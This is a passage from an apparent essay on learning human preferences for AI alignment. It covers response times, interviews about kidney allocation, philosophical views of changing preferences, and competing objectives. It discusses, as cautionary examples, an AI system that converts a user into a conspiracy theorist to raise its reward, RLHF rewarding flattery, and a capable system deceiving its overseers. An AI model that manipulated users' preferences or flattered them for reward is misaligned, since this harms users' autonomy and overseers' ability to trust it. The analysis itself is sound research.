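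The weights fall steeply as answers get slower. With a threshold of 1, a choice made at time 0.25 has a weight of 3.0, compared with 1.0 at time 0.5 and 0.16 at time 1. A choice at time 0.25 counts about 19 times as much as one at time 1. This is correct if quick answers come from strong preferences, but it also gives large weights to annotators who click quickly without reading.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They treated the decisions as anonymous and tried to recover the average weights that people gave to money and delay. The target was an average of models fitted to each person's choices without response times. With 5,000 decisions, the direction of the estimated weights was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for a Bradley–Terry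 model without response times. The improvement was small because the Bradley–Terry model was already close.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used the same experiment in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They fitted a separate model to 100 of each person's choices and predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and also changed the estimated preferences, making people appear more patient.

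Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, go further and argue that a model cannot adapt to a new person from choices alone, even with unlimited data, but can if it also has response times. Their proof assumes that the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, and it covers only a simplified one-layer network that has to convert a summary of the person's choices into preferences by a fixed linear rule. Under the same assumption, ordinary logistic regression could recover the person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the proof shows a limit of the simplified network rather than of choice data.

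### Do the assumptions hold for AI replies?

The method for anonymous annotators assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues proved that if some people are more cautious than others, the estimated threshold approaches that of the least cautious person, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. A careful annotator's slow answers would then look like weak preferences, and hasty annotators would have too much influence. Developers could estimate a separate threshold for each type of task or group of annotators, but this helps only if people within a group are similarly cautious. ResponseRank avoids the problem by comparing each annotator only with themselves, but it needs several answers from each person and a record of who gave them.

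Response times are harder to interpret when people compare AI replies, because two long replies may take minutes to read, while two payments can be read at a glance. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took 4.6 seconds longer on one pair when they departed from their usual choice. An annotator reading 240 words a minute would take about as long to read 18 extra words. Unless the developer accounts for length, differences in reading time could easily hide differences in the time spent deciding.

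Echenique and colleagues show how to subtract reading time if it is the same for every comparison. It would not be the same for replies of different lengths, so they suggest including length among the features that determine the drift. But a change in drift makes one reply more likely to be chosen, whereas extra reading delays the answer whichever reply is chosen. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that reading time may depend on the text, and they prove that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect on their method, but this does not cover differences of a minute or more between comparisons.

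The evidence that response times improve estimates of real people's preferences comes mainly from choices between amounts of money paid at different times. For AI replies, the test on MultiPref found no benefit, though the dataset's long annotation form made a benefit unlikely to appear. A fairer test would use a form on which annotators only choose between replies. Few developers could run one on existing data because, according to Echenique and colleagues, standard alignment datasets do not include response times. MultiPref is an exception, and developers could easily record the times in new datasets.

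### Asking people for their reasons

Repeated questions and response times don't show what a person was trying to achieve. Keswani and colleagues investigated this when they interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney patients. Each person compared three pairs of patients, two of which had produced unstable answers in the earlier kidney study.

People often agreed that a fact mattered but disagreed about why. Most thought time on the waiting list was important, but some saw it as a sign of urgency, some saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to put whoever had waited longest first. Several gave it weight only once a patient had waited at least five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Someone with that rule and someone who cares about fairness would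 both favour a patient who had waited seven years over one who had waited two. They could disagree about patients who had waited one year and three years, because the rule favours neither. A learner trained only on comparisons like the first could not predict that disagreement.

People also differed in why they considered drinking and smoking. Some used a patient's habits to predict whether the new kidney would last, while others held patients responsible for damaging their health. These views would lead to different decisions about a former heavy drinker who had recovered completely.

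The interviews also showed that many people do not weigh every fact separately and add up the results, which is what standard models assume they do. Half of them used cut-offs or treated a fact unevenly, for example by asking whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Some ignored small differences, and some cared about dependants only if they were young children. If someone follows such a rule, a model that gives each dependant the same weight would treat their choices as partly random.

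Reasons can also help distinguish a changed mind from a slip. While explaining themselves, four of the 20 people changed their opinion about whether a fact was relevant. One had said the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then realised they might indicate the patient's quality of life. In a dataset of choices, this would look like inconsistency, but the explanation shows that the person had found a new consideration and would probably stand by the later answer.

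But people may construct a reason after choosing. Two participants who found the same pair of patients difficult each decided on the basis of a single fact. One chose the patient who would gain more years of life, and the other chose the patient who had waited longer. Each may have named a principle they hold, or used whatever fact would let them stop hesitating. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check for considerations that people did not mention. Participants rated explicit rules and weights as closer to how they had decided than following their gut, but repeatedly asking people for reasons may encourage them to describe their decisions as more reasoned than they were. Most of those who said they had weighed the facts could not give exact weights. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

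The students who recognised their own weights for job offers showed that people do have some insight into their own choices. A developer could test a stated reason by turning it into a rule and checking whether the rule predicts the person's choices in new cases, including cases where other plausible reasons would lead to a different choice. Keswani and colleagues could not do this because they had only three comparisons per person. Even a reason that passes the test might be a poor explanation of the person's earlier choices, because they could have adopted it during the interview and followed it since.

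Interviews are also expensive. Each participant received at least $20 for discussing three comparisons, and at that rate a dataset of 200,000 comparisons would cost at least $1.3 million. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to larger surveys. Developers could interview people only when their answers change or a model fits them badly, because that is when their choices leave the most doubt about what they want.

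## Which preferences should count when they change

An interviewer could find out exactly why Ruth changed her answer and still not know which answer an AI system should follow. Choosing requires a view of what makes one answer better than another.

Suppose Ruth joins a study of kidney patients and chooses between the same two patients in each of five sessions. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from a transplant and has waited 2 years for one. Patient B would gain 8 years and has waited 7. Ruth always gives one point for each year of life gained. She gives 0.4 points for each year of waiting in the first session, and this rises by 0.2 each session to 1.2 in the fifth. A would gain 4 more years of life and B has waited 5 years longer, so Ruth picks A when a year of waiting is worth less than 0.8 points. She picks A in the first two sessions, could pick either in the third, and picks B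 in the last two.

### What it means to be wrong about what you want

Realists about value believe that some outcomes are better than others whatever anybody thinks of them. If they are right, and B has the stronger claim, Ruth's first two answers were wrong, and would have been even if she had never changed her mind. When someone gives opposite answers, at least one is wrong, unless the options are equally good or impossible to rank. Realism therefore provides the correct answers that preference data seemed to lack, but choices alone do not show what they are, and someone can give the same wrong answer every time. Realism is also more plausible about who should get a kidney than about which of two poems Ruth should enjoy.

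Some philosophers compare what a person wants now with what the same person would want under better conditions. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. In 1986, Peter Railton considered what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

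On these accounts, Ruth's answer is an error if more information or better thinking would lead her to withdraw it. Her early answers were probably errors if she changed because she learned how hard dialysis is on patients, but the later ones probably were if she had just grown tired of reading every fact. If a fully informed Ruth would still waver, neither answer is an error. David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have first-hand knowledge of every possible life at once, because knowing what some lives are like depends on not having lived others. His objection matters less for a choice between two patients than for one between two careers.

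A person can also be wrong by the standard of their own other commitments. John Rawls described how people adjust their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together. On Sharon Street's constructivist view, what Ruth has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, given the facts. Suppose Ruth believes both that nobody should jump a queue and that doctors should save as many years of life as possible. Her early choices are hard to reconcile with the first belief, and her late choices with the second. Her opposite answers to the same question cannot both fit one set of commitments, but she could restore coherence by keeping either answer and revising the rest. Coherence also gives no grounds for criticising someone whose values are consistently cruel.

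Each account calls for different evidence. A realist would examine arguments about how to allocate kidneys. Brandt or Railton would want to know how Ruth responds to more facts and more time, and someone who cares about coherence would ask what else she believes.

### Five targets for one changing preference

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, the average of the two, or none of these. The choice matters a lot in Ruth's case.

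| Target | Points for a year of waiting | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | 1.2 | Patient B |
| Earliest answer | 0.4 | Patient A |
| Average | 0.8 | A tie |
| Reflective answer | Whatever she would settle on with more information and thought | Unknown |
| None of her answers | Not taken from Ruth | Whoever the hospital's policy favours |

The best reason to follow Ruth's latest answer is that it is the one she now accepts. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a paper on personalised AI advisors, observes that people may revise their wills, withdraw consent and divorce, and attributes this to a general belief that values can change authentically. But Ruth's latest answer may reflect fatigue more than a change in values. It will also go out of date, because RLHF and direct preference optimisation both fix their target when developers collect the data,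 as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out. If Ruth's trend continued, a system trained on her fifth session would be behind by the sixth.

Following the earlier preference makes most sense when the person asked for that in advance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Derek Parfit described a more serious case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman who will inherit land intends to give it to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. It is at least plausible that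 she should keep her promise.

Ruth made no such request, and without one, a past desire seems to stop giving a reason once the person no longer has it. Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Once the desire had gone, he found it hard to believe that he still had a reason to write poems, however long he had wanted to. If a past desire can stop giving a reason in this way, the fact that Ruth once gave less weight to waiting is not, on its own, a reason to give it less weight now.

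Averaging treats all her sessions equally, which is sensible if no session is known to be better than the others. If her true weight were always 0.8 and only her attention varied, averaging would be a good way to find it. But her weight follows a trend, so the average, and therefore the patient it favours, depends on when the researchers stop asking her. After three sessions the average would be 0.6, which favours A. After seven, if the trend continued, it would be 1.0, which favours B.

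Unequal weights do not avoid this difficulty. Some methods give recent choices more influence. If each session counted twice as much as the one before, Ruth's average would be 1.03 and B would get the kidney. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that a decision should combine the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reply that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and that the approach overlooks what makes someone a single person rather than a collection of moments.

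The reflective answer is attractive because it treats learning and fatigue differently. The system would follow Ruth's change if she would endorse it on reflection and ignore it otherwise. But nobody can observe what she would endorse, so the system has to predict it, and her conclusion might depend on which arguments she heard first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper problem that values can change through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience, without the person becoming better informed. Ruth might understand dialysis perfectly in every session and just come to care more about fairness. She would then choose A if she reflected in the first session and B if she reflected in the fifth.

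There are two reasons to follow none of Ruth's answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some people's preferences may not yet be well formed, in which case researchers should show them more cases and wait. The second reason is that the kidney goes to someone else, and patients have a claim to be treated under one public policy, regardless of Ruth's current view. The people who write that policy also change their views, but it can apply equally to everyone until they revise it, and Ruth's answers can inform their revisions. There is no similar reason to put a policy ahead of Ruth's preferences on a matter that mainly affects her, such as what music to play. Her latest answer is then a reasonable default, unless she asked to be held to an earlier one or there are signs that she was tired or misinformed.

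A system that talks to Ruth could ask her about the change. Lang calls following a user's current values "chasing the horizon" and keeping the original ones "dropping anchor", and thinks an advisor should do neither automatically. Lang's proposed advisor keeps two models, one of who the user is and one of who they want to become. It reasons with the user about any gap between their stated values, their aspirations and their behaviour, and does not accept a radical change without a radical justification. It might tell Ruth that she now gives waiting three times as much weight as she did at first, and ask whether she meant to change it.

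Asking users is easy and often sufficient, but the way the system asks can influence the answer. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that whoever controls personalized AI advisors could use them to manipulate users. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the design should rule out third-party interference if developers follow it. Users would still depend on developers, who may have reasons not to follow it.

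### Is there a rational self to recover?

Economists have a version of the same problem. They traditionally judged policies by how well the policies satisfied the preferences people showed in their choices, until experiments showed that choices depend on how someone presents the options. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep using choices without deciding which ones show a person's true preferences. They separate the options from the frame, which is anything about the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect the evaluation, such as the order of the options. Their rule is that x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame.

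If each of Ruth's sessions counts as a frame, B's 5 extra years of waiting are worth between 2 points (5 × 0.4) and 6 points (5 × 1.2). The rule ranks B above A if A would gain less than 2 extra years of life, and A above B if A would gain more than 6. A would gain 4, so the rule gives no ranking.

The rule doesn't require guessing which session was right, but each additional frame can only reduce the number of pairs it ranks. Noise in choices can also remove rankings. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time has a 95% chance of picking y at least once in 300 independent choices, and one such choice is enough to remove the ranking. A learner using real data would first have to decide how many contrary choices to ignore, which again means judging which choices are errors.

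Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard a choice if there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood the options. For example, an American in London might look left, see a clear road and step in front of a car coming from the right. The analyst doesn't need a theory of true preferences to conclude that the pedestrian did not want to be hit.

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a more ambitious approach, which they called "preference purification". Many behavioural economists use it when they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this assumes a rational inner agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They discuss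 a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Giving the customer perfect information, attention and self-control would not necessarily reveal a single preference, because the customer might find the cake more appealing when it is at the front without making any mistake in reasoning.

This is a serious objection to the idea that Ruth's reflective answer already exists, and to learners that assume a fixed set of utilities behind a list of biases. It does not apply to the pedestrian, whose goal never changed and who was mistaken only about the traffic. A learner is therefore better justified in correcting a person's false beliefs about the options than in correcting the weight the person gives to the options' qualities.

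Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want at the time, even if they want different things on different days. An AI system could apply this standard by offering several replies and letting the user choose, although, like the cafeteria, it would have to put one of them first.

### When the system changes the person

Ruth's preferences changed without any system trying to change them. But a system that talks to someone every day may influence what they want and then learn from the preferences it helped to create. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend.

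Carroll and colleagues model this by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step there is a state of the world, s, and a "cognitive state" of the person, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. The system's action, a, can change both:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

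A person's reward function, R_θ, depends on their cognitive state, θ, so the same event can be good according to one reward function and bad according to another. Someone therefore has to specify which reward function to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

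In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first gives each showing a reward of −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each showing +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. The original Bob would rate five showings in a row at −500, and the converted Bob would rate them at +500. Scoring each showing by the preferences Bob has when it begins gives −100 + 400 = +300. A system that maximises this last total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

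Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each has a cost.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Permits any influence the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or satisfy them at the expense of later misery |
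| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence |
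| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Requires the designer to choose well, and can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Maximizing initial reward can push people into lives they come to dislike, even though a system that ignores later preferences gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy, and he will pursue it only if his assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10. A system that serves Derek's original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. Retraining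 might not help, because Bob would say again that he wanted more of the same.

Changing how far ahead the system plans does not remove the problem. A system that plans further ahead has more opportunities to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so. But a system that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait, because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

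ParetoUD comes closest to guaranteeing no harm. It allows the system to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it avoids choosing between conflicting evaluations but gives little guidance when they conflict, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

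These examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also have to interpret existing methods to match them with objectives. They compare RLHF for language models to the final reward objective, since annotators judge a reply after reading it and may have been swayed by flattery or a confident tone. This describes the incentive reasonably well, but a single reply seldom changes what an annotator wants in life.

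Whatever the numbers, the designer has to choose whose evaluation counts, even though the model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics can describe a good influence or a bad one. If Bob's story involved a worthwhile interest that he initially disliked, many people would want the system to encourage it. Carroll and colleagues do not expect to find one objective that is best everywhere, but they note that people often help one another acceptably without such an objective.

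Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how a system influences preferences over time. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound beliefs, protected from manipulation and empowering for the person. They would still allow systems some influence, because schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences deliberately, often for good reasons.

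Bob's case shows that applying these conditions still takes a lot of judgement. After his conversion, he might have coherent preferences and endorse them. The clearest objection to counting these preferences is that his new beliefs are false, which outsiders can check for most conspiracy theories. Checking would be harder if he had converted to a religion or come to value solitude over friendship.

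### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that learning a single score can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one quality against another. But they argue that preferences across a person's whole life are too changeable and incomplete to guide a system, and that some are unacceptable. They propose that a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

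They support this by observing that annotators who say which reply is more helpful or less harmful are usually applying a standard. RLHF therefore already teaches models an approximation of that standard, and the annotators' preferences are only evidence about it. On this reading, if Ruth calls the same reply harmful on Monday and harmless on Thursday, at least one of her answers is wrong, provided the standard has not changed and is precise enough to settle the case.

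Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that admits uncertainty about what the user wants. It helps the user make an informed decision when a choice is hard, rather than pretending to know the answer. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help harm other people. Such an assistant could remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask if she still wants it to apply, but it would not soothe her worries about her health just to make her easier to satisfy. It would still learn each user's preferences, but separately from learning how to help.

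The proposal deals well with Bob and Alice, because few people think a good assistant would convert Bob without his agreement. It is less helpful where people disagree about the role itself. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both accept principles such as autonomy and justice but can still want different things from an AI system. Li also warns that negotiating standards favours groups with the time and institutions to take part.

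Standards can also conflict with what a user wants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that standards suited to a role may sometimes override preferences to serve people better. Someone has to decide when, and a developer who overrides preferences too readily could dismiss any inconvenient one as bad for the user. A committee that writes the standards might also judge the same refusal appropriate one month and patronising the next, so moving from preferences to standards does not remove noise. It does give the committee something public to debate and correct.

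Pattison, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defends preference-based methods against critics who consider them morally thin. Pattison compares these methods to theories of justice that aim to reduce evident injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. On this view, local judgements and constant updating are strengths, because people can often tell that one reply is worse than another without agreeing on what an ideal assistant would be, and developers can keep revising a model as they find new harms.

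This is a good defence of using comparisons to fix faults that people recognise, but it is weaker when the system has influenced the people making the comparisons. If a model has made its users fonder of flattery, they may rate more flattery as an improvement in each round of feedback. Pattison's approach needs some evidence of harm that does not depend on users' current approval. A supporter of role standards could accept the rest of the approach, since comparisons are also a practical way to find out where a standard is unclear.

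### Whether people must check what a system has learned

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing about combining human and AI judgements to oversee advanced systems, described humans as "definitionally accurate" about human values. A commenter named Charlie objected on an online forum that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them. Bridgers replied for the group that the term was misleading. They meant that people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get, and that an action nobody would endorse under the best conditions cannot be in line with those values.

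One proposed remedy for inconsistency is to improve the conditions under which people state their preferences. Carefully chosen people could deliberate on a series of questions, and an AI system could turn their answers into a draft constitution with examples of how it would apply. The people would then criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

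Charlie thought this was doomed as a main strategy. People are not very consistent even in neutral conditions, and their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument. Some people also regard their snap judgements as an important part of who they are, and would not want deliberation to replace them. Charlie proposed learning "a notion of human values that's robust to our inconsistency and disagreement". A system that predicted people well enough could predict how a committee would respond to a proposal without the committee having to meet.

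Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the system's predictions were accurate, or that its model of human values was robust. They accepted that people could be less involved once tests had shown that a system was reliable, but expected some checking to remain necessary because values change and a capable system might deceive its overseers. Charlie had argued that real committees are easier to manipulate than predicted ones. That is a fair concern, but outsiders have less chance to notice manipulation or a mistake when the prediction is hidden inside a system.

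Both proposals depend on choices that prediction cannot settle. Someone has to decide who sits on the committee, what its members read and how long they deliberate. "Robust" could mean following only the values that survive every reasonable way of resolving people's inconsistencies, but this would often give no answer, just as Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives none for Ruth. It could also mean choosing the best single interpretation of what people want, which requires a standard for "best". If the committee would approve a proposal on Monday and reject it on Thursday, a perfect prediction would reproduce both verdicts without showing which to follow. A real committee might be just as inconsistent, but its members could compare the two verdicts and say which they would defend.
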